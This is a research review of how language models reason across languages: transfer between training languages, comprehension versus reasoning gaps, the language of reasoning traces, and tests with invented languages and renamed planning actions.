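Hu and colleagues trained their models to give the right answers to simple questions. Developers now often train models to write long solutions, using two main methods. In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A model that imitates English solutions might pick up their wording along with their logic. This seems less likely when the model only has to reach the right answer, so reasoning learned through reinforcement learning might transfer better to other languages.

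To find out, Huang, Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B both ways on English, Chinese or German versions of the same math problems (*Beyond English-Centric Training*, 2025).

| MGSM accuracy (%), Qwen2.5 3B | English | German | Bengali | Swahili | Average of 10 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 63.4 | 33.5 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 31.8 |
| Supervised, in English | 64.7 | 50.7 | 26.2 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
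| Reinforcement, in English | 85.8 | 70.8 | 47.5 | 9.5 | 62.7 |
| Supervised, in German | 63.9 | 57.5 | 28.8 | 8.4 | 46.3 |
| Reinforcement, in German | 91.0 | 80.5 | 63.3 | 15.9 | 71.5 |

Reinforcement learning gave much higher scores than supervised training in nearly every language, and Huang and colleagues conclude that it generalises better between languages. But it also gave much higher scores in English, so the model may just have learned more. Scores relative to English are a fairer measure of transfer. On Qwen, the nine other languages averaged 67 percent of the English score after supervised training in English and 70 percent after reinforcement learning. On SmolLM3 3B, the figures were 60 and 71 percent. Reinforcement learning probably transfers better, but most of its lead on Qwen comes from improving the model in every language.

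Supervised training in English raised the Bengali score by 25 points and the English score by about 1. If the model had transferred a better method from English to Bengali, the English score should have risen more. Part of the Bengali improvement may therefore come from learning something more basic than reasoning, such as putting the final answer in the required format, which the model might already have done in English.

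On a harder set of competition problems, the advantage of reinforcement learning varied by language. After training in English, reinforcement learning and supervised training scored within a point of each other in French and Spanish, and supervised training was 5 points ahead in German. In Japanese, reinforcement learning was ahead by 54 percent to 18 percent.

German was a better training language than English for reinforcement learning, and even raised Qwen's English score more than English training did. A skill a model learns from German problems and uses on English ones can't depend on English wording in the questions. But the model may have worked on the German problems in English, and Huang and colleagues think a mismatch between the languages of the question and the reasoning could help explain the result.

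Performance in Swahili hardly improved under any of these methods. The training gave the model a much better way to solve school problems, which it could use in German and to some extent in Bengali. The most likely reason it couldn't do so in Swahili is that it didn't understand the questions.

### How much of the gap is misunderstanding

Kang and colleagues tried to measure this for models that write a reasoning trace. They divided the gap between a language and the model's best language into three parts, for understanding the question, reasoning, and stating the final answer. They then ran each problem in four ways:

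- unchanged;
- with a correct English translation at the start of the trace, to remove misunderstandings;
- taking the answer from the trace instead of the final reply, to remove errors in stating it;
- with both changes.

The effect of the translation could depend on whether the answer is taken from the final reply or from the trace, so they measured both and averaged them. In the easiest set of problems, the translation raised Qwen3-4B's Swahili score by 58.7 points using the final reply and 58.4 points using the trace. Understanding therefore accounts for about 58.5 points of the 67.2-point gap between Swahili and English. They calculated the part for stating the answer in the same way and attributed the rest to reasoning. This method gives the following results for their published scores.

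| Qwen3-4B, percentage points | Total gap | Understanding | Stating the answer | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, school math | 67.2 | 58.5 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Telugu, school math | 26.6 | 18.1 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| German, school math | 8.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Swahili, competition math | 25.1 | 21.5 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

In school math, the part of the gap that understanding doesn't explain is about the same size for Swahili, Telugu and German, although the total gaps are very different. Understanding explains most of the gap where it is large, but less than half of the small gap in German.

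The remaining gap is not enough to show that the model reasons worse about German problems. The team could not intervene on reasoning directly, so the gap includes everything their two changes didn't fix. Some of the easiest problems come from MGSM and may have inherited its translation errors. If a German question differs from the original, a model that follows the German gets the problem wrong, and an English translation in the trace gives it two conflicting versions of the question.

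The team also found a link with comprehension when comparing languages. Across ten languages and five models, the better a model translated a language into English, the closer its math score in that language came to its best score, with a correlation of 0.95. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that translation quality was a good indicator of success on nine other tests across 14 models. These correlations fit the idea that comprehension is the obstacle, but they can't establish it, because more training text in a language should improve both translation and everything else a model does in that language.

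### Detecting misunderstandings and translating only those questions

If misunderstanding is the main problem, a system could save effort by translating only the questions the model misunderstands, but it would need to recognise them. Kang and colleagues counted a question as understood if the model got it right without a translation, and as misunderstood if the model got it right only with the English translation. They left out questions the model got wrong both times.

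They compared several detectors on Qwen3-4B's school-math answers. Each score below is the average of a detector's success rate on misunderstood questions and its success rate on understood ones, so a detector can't score well by always choosing the more common kind.

| Detector | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Small classifier reading the model's last hidden state | 85.5 |
| Small language model trained to read the question and trace | 85.2 |
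| Average confidence in each token of the trace | 77.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reading the trace without special training | 71.7 |
| Guessing from each language's usual rate of misunderstanding | 66.2 |
| The model's own judgement of whether it understood | 61.6 |

The model often writes that a question is confusing, yet when the team asked it whether it had understood, its answers predicted understanding less well than the language of the question did. The trained detectors did better and also worked in French, Marathi and Wolof, which were not in their training data. But they were less accurate on science questions and on gpt-oss-20b.

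The team then used the hidden-state classifier for what they call selective translation. When the classifier detected a misunderstanding, they translated the question with GPT-4.1 and put the translation at the start of the trace.

| Qwen3-4B, accuracy (%) | No translation | Selective | All translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math, average of 10 languages | 81.1 | 88.0 | 89.4 |
| School math, Swahili | 29.3 | 81.3 | 85.3 |
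| School math, Telugu | 69.9 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
| Science and engineering, average of 10 languages | 72.7 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

On school math, selective translation gave 83 percent of the benefit of translating every question while translating only 19 percent of them. The 19 percent is an average over languages the model mostly understands; in Swahili, the system translated 86 percent of the questions. On science and engineering questions, selective translation gave only 42 percent of the benefit, because it missed more of the questions where translation would have corrected the model's answer.

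### If-then statements in four languages

The comprehension account predicts hardly any gap in languages that a model understands well. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* offers a test of this. The study gave 25 models short scenarios in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one, Mary says that Paul will get 50 euros if he mows the lawn, and he hasn't mown it. Most people conclude that he didn't get the money, although Mary never said what would happen if he didn't mow. In another, Mary says that there is pizza in the oven if John is hungry, and John isn't hungry. Many people conclude that there is pizza anyway.

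Average accuracy ranged only from 63.9 percent in English to 65.2 percent in Catalan, and adding language as a variable to the statistical model didn't improve its fit. The differences between models were far larger. About half of the models followed formal logic and drew neither conclusion. Several others read every "if" as "only if". This reading gives the usual answer about the lawn but the wrong one about the pizza.

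These errors are more informative than the equal averages. Two separate routines could be equally accurate by coincidence, but they would be less likely to make the same mistake with "if". A shared rule is the simpler explanation, though separate routines could also arrive at the same rule if the training texts use "if" similarly in all four languages. Three of the languages are closely related, and all four have much in common. Some models also answered Catalan questions in Spanish or English, so they were not always working in the language of the question.

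### Whether understanding and reasoning come apart

All of this assumes that understanding a problem can be separated from reasoning about it, but the two are hard to separate in a school math problem. For example, to understand that Patchy had three times as many kittens as the sisters adopted, a model has to work out which number the comparison refers to. After that, only a multiplication and an addition remain. If researchers count everything before the arithmetic as understanding, they will naturally find that most errors are failures of understanding.

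This objection is weaker for competition problems, which require a lot of reasoning even from a solver who understands every word. On these problems too, an English translation raised Qwen3-4B's Swahili score from 28.8 to 50.4 percent, close to its 53.9 percent in English. If the model struggled with long chains of inference in Swahili problems even after understanding them, the remaining gap with its English score should have been larger.

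A more serious difficulty is that a model with an English translation in its trace can reason from the English. Kang and colleagues point out that the models wrote most of their reasoning in English, and that a model that reasons in other languages may have no distinct stage of understanding. So what they call reasoning is reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question. We would expect the small remainder in Swahili whether the model has a universal reasoning component or can reason only in English and has to convert every problem first.

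Their tests with other target languages don't settle this. When they translated the questions into Spanish, Arabic, Thai or Telugu instead of English, English worked best overall, and results got worse as the target language became less common in training data. They suggest that the model also misunderstands some of the translations, but it could equally be reasoning better from English text. It would be useful to test the Swahili question rewritten in simpler Swahili, or with its quantities and relations listed as equations. If either helped as much as an English translation, the benefit would have to come from understanding the question better.

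Being able to translate a question may not be enough, either. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes understanding as a major bottleneck even for models that translate well. A model might translate a Swahili problem perfectly into English when asked, yet fail to use that meaning when it solves the problem. It is unclear whether this would be a failure of understanding or of reasoning, because the fault would lie in passing information from one to the other.

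Some other evidence doesn't depend on English in the reasoning trace. In Lasbordes and colleagues' experiments, models that had learned from the same material in each language did almost as well when they reasoned in that language as in English. Hu and colleagues allowed their models to produce only the letter of an answer, or yes or no. The models couldn't write out a translation first, so a skill they had learned from English examples must have transferred to the Chinese questions within the models' layers. This result covers only problems that needed a few operations each, and the layers may still have represented them in a form close to English.

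## Writing out the reasoning in English or in another language

A model that writes a reasoning trace can do some of its reasoning in text, and most models write that text in English even when the question is in Hindi or Thai. Researchers can make them use another language and measure how accuracy changes.

The results are hard to interpret because each step of a model's reasoning depends on the text it has already written. For example, a model working in Swahili might correctly calculate that Patchy had 21 kittens but write a clumsy sentence that attributes them to Trixie. The next step builds on that sentence, so the final answer may be wrong even if the model infers equally well in every language.

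### Forcing a trace into a language

The simplest way to get a model to reason in a particular language is to tell it to, but *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models often use another language instead. The study tested six open models on math and science questions in 11 languages. One was R1-Distill 32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek retrained to reason like its much larger R1. When told to think in French about French competition problems, it wrote 97 percent of its reasoning traces in English, and when told to think in Japanese about Japanese ones, it wrote 80 percent in Chinese. It almost always used Russian when told to, so it doesn't avoid every language other than English and Chinese.

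A prefix works better. The researcher writes the first sentence of the trace, right after the marker that opens it, and the model continues from there. Qi and colleagues used translations of "By request, I will start thinking in", followed by the name of the language. A Swahili opening makes the model more likely to continue in Swahili. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) calls this language forcing. Language forcing can't supply a missing ability, because, as *Building Multilingual Bridges* points out, prompting only shifts probability towards something the model can already do.

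| R1-Distill 32B | Traces in the requested language, instruction → prefix | Accuracy, instruction → prefix |
|---|---|---|
| School math (MGSM) | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Competition math (AIME) | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| Expert-level science (GPQA) | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |

On school math, 94 percent of the traces were already in the requested language, so the prefix had little left to change, and forcing did not seem to lower accuracy. Skywork-OR1 32B, another model in the study, allows a better comparison. Its accuracy fell by 3.5 points on MGSM, 15.2 on AIME and 13.8 on GPQA, but the prefix also changed the language of far fewer traces on MGSM than on the other two tests. On each test, the model lost between 22 and 24 correct answers for every 100 traces that changed language.

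These averages cover every pairing of question and trace language, including German questions with Thai traces. The loss could differ for people who want a trace in the language of their question. Qi and colleagues also trained a smaller model on as few as 100 examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. It then used the requested language more often, but still lost accuracy.

### English against the language of the question

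Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, used an instruction and a prefix to make six open models reason either in English or in the language of the question. Reasoning in English usually led to more correct answers on MGSM, with a larger advantage for languages less common in training data. The advantage was much larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions that the team translated into Danish and five Indian languages. The gap was smaller for Danish, which has the most training text of the six languages.

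When the models reasoned in English, their GPQA scores were fairly similar whatever the language of the question, so they must have understood most of the Hindi and Telugu questions. Their lower scores when they reasoned in Hindi or Telugu probably come from a later stage, which could be recalling facts, inferring or writing. Recall is a plausible cause because GPQA requires a lot of specialist knowledge, so the larger gap on GPQA doesn't show that inference depends more on language when problems are harder.

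Saji and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini count reasoning behaviours in the MGSM traces of one model, QwQ-32B. The English traces contained more sub-goals, checks of results, abandoned approaches and instances of working backwards from the goal. Longer traces have more room for all of these, so the counts alone don't show that the model reasons more carefully in English.

Reasoning in English can also introduce errors, because the model has to restate the question in English. In one Hindi problem, Mike has five pen pals and stops writing to two of them. He sends each of the others two five-page letters a week and takes six minutes per page. In the Hindi trace, the model multiplied 3 × 2 × 5 × 6 and correctly got 180 minutes, or 3 hours. In the English trace, it wrote that Mike sends two letters a week, leaving out "to each of them", and got 2 hours. Two letters would take only one hour, so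 the model must have made another mistake, perhaps by counting replies separately.

For low-resource languages on MGSM, GPT-4o mini attributed 77 percent of the wrong answers from English traces to such translation errors. The share was 30 percent for high-resource languages, and it ranged from 33 to 44 percent on GPQA. These are shares of the wrong answers, so if English traces solve 90 percent of the problems in a language, a 77 percent share is fewer than 8 problems in 100. GPT-4o mini's labels matched those of human annotators in 77 percent of 150 cases. It was given only the question and the English trace, so it could detect a mistranslation but couldn't determine whether a Hindi trace would have led to the right answer.

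### How reinforcement learning moves traces into English

Models can also drift into English partway through a trace. Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer*, saw this happen often even when the whole prompt was in another language. Reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit without any reward for English. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each attempt at a problem against the others:

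advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model attempts a Ukrainian problem eight times, six times in Ukrainian and twice in English. Two of the Ukrainian attempts and both English ones are correct. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. The average advantage is 1 for the English attempts and −0.33 for the Ukrainian ones. Training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely, so the next group of attempts will probably contain more English.

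*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained three small models on school math problems in five languages, rewarding only correct answers. It calls the result cross-lingual collapse.

| Model and training language | Accuracy, before → after | Words in that language, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
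| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B, Korean | 6.6% → 46.5% | 93.7% → 14.3% |

OLMo 2, which learned mostly from English, switched to English from all five languages. Llama and Qwen did not switch from Chinese or Japanese, and the study concludes that switching depends on how much text a model has seen in a language. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama switched from Ukrainian but not from Thai, and Qwen did the opposite. Each successful attempt in English makes further English attempts more likely, so a few lucky attempts early in training may determine whether a model switches.

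In the Ukrainian run, Llama's accuracy jumped between steps 100 and 250, just as it switched to writing its reasoning in English. The model probably didn't learn much new math in so short a time. It more likely began to use an ability it already had when writing in English. But the Thai run shows that Llama could improve almost as much without switching to English.

Harder problems can trigger the collapse. After 2,000 training steps on Korean school math, 94 percent of the words in Qwen's traces were still Korean. When the training mix included harder problems, the share fell to 14.5 percent. Accuracy on MATH500, a harder test, was 46.7 percent instead of 27.1, though some of that improvement must come from training on harder problems.

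### Rewarding the right language

Rewarding target-language words, as DeepSeek had done for R1, kept Llama's traces in Ukrainian, but accuracy rose less. Making the model's choice of tokens less random during training also kept the traces in Ukrainian, because it gave the model fewer chances to switch to English. In one such run, about 81 percent of the words stayed Ukrainian and accuracy reached 65.6 percent. This was a gain of nearly 12 points, compared with 17 in the run that switched to English, so most of the improvement was possible in Ukrainian.

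The effect of a language reward depends on what it checks. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes the one used for CURE-Med, a multilingual system for medical questions:

reward = 0.65 × correctness + 0.30 × language consistency + 0.05 × format

A correct, well-formatted answer in the wrong language still scores 0.70, twice as much as a wrong answer in the right language. The language check applies only to the final answer, so the reasoning trace can stay in English.

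A trace can also pass a language check without being fully in the target language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined a method that combines a language check with a reward for matching the model's English reasoning. Its traces often mixed Chinese and English with just enough of the target language to pass the automatic language detector.

### When other languages do as well or better

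English is not always the best language for a reasoning trace. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, found that Qwen2.5 7B did better on MGSM, averaged over the question languages, when it answered in Chinese than in English. It also often did better when it could choose the language.

During training, the model made one attempt at each problem with no set language and four in languages drawn at random from a list of ten. Average MGSM accuracy across all languages rose from 63.2 to 75.9 percent, compared with 73.0 percent when the model trained with English responses only. Accuracy on the English questions was 94.0 percent instead of 90.4 percent.

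Yet the model trained in many languages also ended up answering in English. At first it answered 59 percent of the Thai training questions in Chinese and the rest in Thai. After one pass through the training data, 82 percent of its answers were in Chinese, and after three passes 99.7 percent were in English. Wu and colleagues think that the early variety of languages helped the model explore different ways to solve a problem. This benefit doesn't depend on any of the languages being better than English for reasoning.

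English may lose its advantage when the model has to work from a lot of text in another language. In *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) had Qwen3-30B answer German questions about the fictional world of a role-playing game. The model had almost no information about this world, so it had to search German sourcebooks. When a question needed only one passage, a larger Qwen model rated the answer on a scale of 1 to 5. Human experts rated the other answers.

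| Reasoning trace | One passage needed (585 questions) | Several passages needed (30 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.90 | 2.78 |
| English, without forcing | 3.72 | 3.01 |
| German, forced | 3.70 | 2.89 |
| English, forced | 3.67 | 3.00 |
| French, forced | 3.49 | 2.78 |

German and English traces did about equally well on the larger set. German traces beat French ones there by a statistically significant margin, although Qwen3 generally scores higher on French benchmarks than on German ones. Hauck and colleagues conclude that reasoning in the documents' language helps, separately from how well the model knows that language. But they also noticed that the model sometimes searched the German books in French when reasoning in French, so some of the French deficit may come from worse search results. Repeating the experiment with French documents would show whether the advantage reverses.

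The score without a reasoning trace was high partly because the automatic judge tended to rate short answers higher. Still, reasoning in English had no measurable benefit over reasoning in German on questions that mainly required reading.

Even if English traces are better on average, traces in other languages may not improve by imitating them. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026), in *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, measured 16 properties of math traces in ten languages, with each trace in the language of its question. For every property, they estimated

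effect = predicted accuracy one standard deviation above the average − predicted accuracy one standard deviation below it

Most properties had effects in the same direction in English and in the other languages taken together, but individual languages sometimes differed. On school math, for example, more self-checking was associated with higher accuracy in English but lower accuracy in Swahili and Telugu.

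Checking may not itself harm reasoning in Swahili, since a model may keep going back over a question because it hasn't understood it. Bengali traces that discussed possible translation errors in the question, for instance, were right 28 percentage points less often than other Bengali traces. Still, the Swahili finding makes it doubtful that adding more of the checks that Saji and colleagues counted in English would improve a Swahili trace.

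Ki and colleagues also generated 32 traces per question and tested ways of selecting one. On AIME, choosing the trace with the largest share of steps that led directly to the answer raised accuracy by up to 10 percent. Choosing the trace most similar to an English one did not improve accuracy significantly. Whether a step is useful seems not to depend on its language or on how closely it resembles what the model would write in English.

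### Cutting the trace short

If a model works out the answer in its layers before writing an explanation, the language of its reasoning trace may matter little. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, by Yihong Liu, Raoyuan Zhao and colleagues, tests this. The team forced three sizes of R1-Distill to reason in the language of the question. They then cut each trace off at successive points, in steps of 10 percent for MGSM and 5 percent for AIME, and made the model give a number immediately.

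A correct answer means little if it already appears in the part of the trace that the model can see. The team therefore calculated, at each cut,

accuracy × (1 − share of correctly solved problems whose answer is already in the trace)

and averaged the results into a latent reasoning score. If the model solves 60 percent of problems at some cut, and the answer is already there for a quarter of those, the value is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

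| R1-Distill 32B | English | French | Chinese | Thai | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math, average accuracy over all cuts | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| School math, latent reasoning score | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Competition math, average accuracy over all cuts | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Competition math, latent reasoning score | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

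In several high-resource languages, the model solved about a fifth of the school problems with no trace. In other cases, the trace already contained part of the solution. For example, if a trace of the kitten problem stops after "Patchy had 21", only an addition remains, so a correct answer at that point doesn't show that the model solved the whole problem internally.

Liu and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is weaker in low-resource languages. The scores are lower, but mostly because the model solves fewer problems in those languages. Dividing the score by the average accuracy gives the share of correct answers that came before the answer appeared in the trace, which is 71 percent in English and 79 percent in Swahili. When the model gets a Swahili problem right, it is at least as likely as in English to get it right before writing the answer.

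The latent reasoning score also depends on when a model writes its answer. Nemotron-32B, a reasoning model, often states the answer in the first fifth of its trace and then keeps checking it. On school math, its average accuracy over the cuts was 0.88 in English and 0.34 in Swahili, but its latent reasoning score was only 0.11 in English, compared with 0.18 in Swahili. The higher Swahili score therefore doesn't show that Nemotron computes more internally in Swahili.

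On competition problems, R1-Distill rarely reached the answer early in any language. It evidently needs the written steps to solve them, so the language of those steps can affect how it computes the answer. On school problems, the written steps may often do little more than record an answer the model has already reached.

### Hidden states during the trace

Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct number across layers. Within each model, the curves had nearly the same shape in every language, and the team concludes that the languages share a mechanism. But the number's first token is the same in every language, so the curves could also match because the later layers prepare any numerical answer in a similar way.

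In a comparison of hidden states, those for high-resource languages, including Chinese and Russian, were closer to English than those for Japanese or Telugu. German states were about as close to English when the model got the problem wrong as when it got it right. Thai states were closer when the model was right, and Swahili states were further away in both cases. If closeness to English came only from reaching the same correct answer, German states should have been further away when the answer was wrong. The closeness could still come from the shared content of the problem. The comparison also matched traces by percentage of their length, so the matched states may come from different steps of the reasoning.

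### Ruling out memorised answers

The MGSM problems have been public for years, so a model that answers without a reasoning trace might be remembering the solution. To check this, Liu and colleagues took the problems that a model had solved without a trace at least once in ten attempts and edited them in two ways.

In one version, the researchers changed a single number so that the old answer should no longer be correct. For example, with 8 adopted kittens instead of 7, the family would have 44 kittens instead of 40. Without a reasoning trace, the 32B model still gave the old answer to 32 percent of the edited English problems, 37 percent of the Swahili ones and 47 percent of the Japanese ones. When it could write a new trace, these figures fell to between 20 and 26 percent.

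These figures probably overstate memorisation, because the team counted a match if any of ten attempts gave the old answer, and about 10 percent of the edits hadn't changed the answer. But the test doesn't show that the model solved the remaining problems, since a model that no longer gives the old answer of 40 may not give the new answer of 44 either.

In the other version, the team reworded the problem and kept the numbers. Without a reasoning trace, the 32B model solved 81 percent of the reworded English problems and 83 percent of the Swahili ones. The smallest model solved 70 and 45 percent. Some failures are expected even without rewording, because a model that solved a problem once in ten attempts may have guessed the answer. It is hard to explain the large model's results by memory of the exact wording, although the model could have recognised a problem from its numbers. Memorisation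 therefore accounts for some of the early answers, but probably not most of them.

### Writing and computing

Reasoning traces often differ between languages. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared traces that reached the same correct answer and found differences in the steps or their order in all 21 language pairs it tested. These differences don't necessarily mean that a model reasons separately in each language, because two English traces can also differ in this way. A model may be able to justify an answer in several ways, and the language may only influence which one it writes down.

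The advantage of English traces is therefore best understood as evidence that models write most reliably in English. Models get far more practice at writing long solutions in English, and when Lasbordes and colleagues trained specialist models on traces in each model's own language, those models lost only a few points. Better results from English text are compatible with an underlying computation that is close to English, shared by all languages or specific to one.

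Giving a model a partly finished reasoning trace could help separate problems with writing from problems with inference. An experimenter could translate the first half of a correct English trace into Swahili, check the translation, and ask the model for the number that the next step produces. If the model did as well as it does with the English original, its usual drop in accuracy in Swahili would probably come from the sentences it writes. If it did worse, it would be having trouble either reading the Swahili steps or reasoning from them, and asking it to restate those steps would help show which.

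## Tests with invented languages, renamed objects and other notations

A model that solves the kitten problem in both English and Swahili may have learned a separate pattern for each language, since both were in its training text. This explanation is less likely if the model can also follow the rules of a language invented for the test, or plan with renamed actions, because it can't do so using only phrases it has seen before. But researchers usually explain the invented rules and new names in English, and the model can translate them back into English words first, so these tests don't rule out reasoning in English.

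### Languages invented for the test

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the view that a model's output reflects only which words and symbols tend to occur together. They described made-up languages to four models without giving examples of correct output, and ran one of the models both with and without a reasoning trace. Each model produced 50 outputs for each set of rules.

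In the simplest test, the prompt listed letter pairs that are very rare in English. One version presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. Another included the same list but asked for an ordinary English story. If models only repeat what is in the prompt, the stories from both versions should contain similar numbers of rare pairs.

| Median share of rare letter pairs in the output | English story, no list | English story, with list | Story in the new language |
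|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 32B, with trace | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, no trace | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Every model clearly distinguished using the letter pairs from merely seeing them, except Llama, the only one not trained to follow instructions. The test doesn't show much more than that, because it counts letter pairs and doesn't measure whether the "story" means anything.

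In a second test, the models still used English but had to add an irrelevant verb, marked with the ending "-qw", next to each main verb. When the prompt also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main one, every model produced less similar pairs. This goes against a strong tendency, since neighbouring verbs in ordinary text are usually related.

The translation tests were the hardest, and they had answer keys. One required translating between two invented languages under about 15 rules. In the first language, "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so a model that copied the ending of a past-tense verb would move the event into the future. The second language also changes the word order and uses a metaphor of time for relatives, so John's grandfather is "he-before-before-John".

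The other translation test had about 17 rules and required an answer in digits and punctuation. The prompt spelled out the digits as words, so the model couldn't copy the symbols it needed. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes 354075608095!-, which breaks down as follows:

- 354 is "her" (3 for a pronoun, 5 for female, 4 for possession);
- 756 is "mother's" (7 for a parent, 5 for female, 6 for possession);
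- 8 is "cat";
- 95! is "was happy" (9 for "to be", 5 for the past, ! for a good feeling);
- 0 is a space, and the final hyphen ends the sentence.

On the first translation, all the models came closer to the answer key than random strings did. On the second, Qwen with a trace had a median similarity to the key of 0.65 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with a trace sometimes matched the key exactly.

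### Whether the rules were really new

Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training corpora for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one, at most four times in any corpus and apparently in unrelated contexts. They also used the corpora to predict how a partly written translation would continue. In 11 of 12 attempts, the most likely next token wasn't in the rest of the correct translation, and in the twelfth it was there but didn't fit at the start.

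These checks make it very unlikely that the models had memorised the answers, but they are weaker evidence that the models hadn't been trained on similar tasks. The largest corpus contained more than 420,000 mentions of constructed languages, and the web has many ciphers and grammar exercises. The developers of GPT-4o, Qwen and Llama may also have used text that isn't in these corpora. During early trials, ChatGPT seemed to reproduce a fragment of one rule weeks later, so Zimmerman and colleagues don't rule out exposure completely.

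Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models form abstractions based on the meaning of the instructions. The results support a modest version of this. A model could hardly produce the right string of digits from familiar sequences alone, because the string is so unlike ordinary text, so something in the model must represent what the rules require. But applying 17 stated rules one after another is closer to using a codebook than to working out how many kittens a family has, and Zimmerman and colleagues say they don't claim to demonstrate reasoning.

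The steep drop on the digit translation could mean that models depend on familiar forms of output, but tokenization could also explain it. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes would split the example into 354, 075, 608 and 095, which doesn't match most of the word boundaries. A trace probably helps because the model can first write down in English what each digit stands for. The rules were also in English, so the tests don't show that a model could do the same from rules in Swahili.

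### Puzzles in real but little-known languages

Puzzles from linguistics olympiads, which are contests for school students, require more inference because the solver has to work out the rules. A typical puzzle gives a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, then asks for new translations. *UNVEILING* (Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten models' answers to 64 such puzzles in 41 low-resource languages. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, all date from 2024 or earlier.

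Using real languages brings back the problem of prior knowledge. GPT-4o could still answer some questions after Choudhary and colleagues removed the example sentences, so they discarded 22 of the 45 puzzles they had taken from the UK contest.

On the remaining puzzles, models did better when more of a puzzle's grammatical features also existed in English, and worse when its words had more parts, such as endings for person or tense. All the models solved a puzzle with no such parts, in the Nigerian language Engenni, but none answered more than one question correctly in a puzzle with many, in the Mexican language Ayutla Mixe.

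Choudhary and colleagues describe the first result as an English bias. However, English words have few internal parts, so puzzles that resemble English will often have simple words, and the correlations can't fully separate the effects of these two traits. When the team marked the boundaries between the parts of words, the better models' scores rose. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in dividing up the words, which comes before inferring the rules.

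### Planning with misleading names

An experimenter can also keep the problem in English and change only the names. BlocksWorld is a planning puzzle in which a solver rearranges stacks of blocks using the four actions "pick up", "put down", "stack" and "unstack". Mystery BlocksWorld keeps the same rules but gives the actions and relations unrelated names, so "pick up" might become "attack" and "is on top of" might become "craves". The prompt states the rules in full, so a solver that relied only on them would do equally well on both versions.

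Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, found large losses instead.

| Accuracy on 300 puzzles | Usual names | Unrelated names |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 18% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 81% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 38% | 0% |

The team then tested QwQ, a model trained to write long reasoning traces, on 14 more sets of names. Its accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 percent. It did worst when the names suggested another coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting, and better when they were largely unrelated to each other. The ordinary meanings of the words therefore seem to cause more of the errors than the unfamiliarity of the names.

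Meaningless names made a poor test. When the team used random strings, QwQ identified the puzzle as BlocksWorld and finished in about 2,000 tokens instead of its usual 15,000 to 20,000. The team left this set out of its analysis of the hidden states.

### How the states change during the trace

Kharlapenko and colleagues wanted to know whether QwQ's representation of "attack" comes to resemble its representation of whatever word means "pick up" in another version. At regular points in the traces, they averaged the hidden states at each action's name and subtracted what the actions had in common:

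action vector = average state for this action − average state for all four actions

Early in the trace, the vectors for the same action under different names had little in common. They became more similar until about 7,000 tokens, around the point where QwQ usually stops examining single actions and starts chaining them together. Vectors from ordinary BlocksWorld also moved towards this shared form.

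The vectors for different actions moved apart at the same time, which the team takes as a sign that the model learns to distinguish the actions. Some of this separation follows from the arithmetic. The four shared vectors add up to zero after the subtraction, so if "attack" moves closer to the shared vector for "pick up", the sum of its dot products with the other three must fall.

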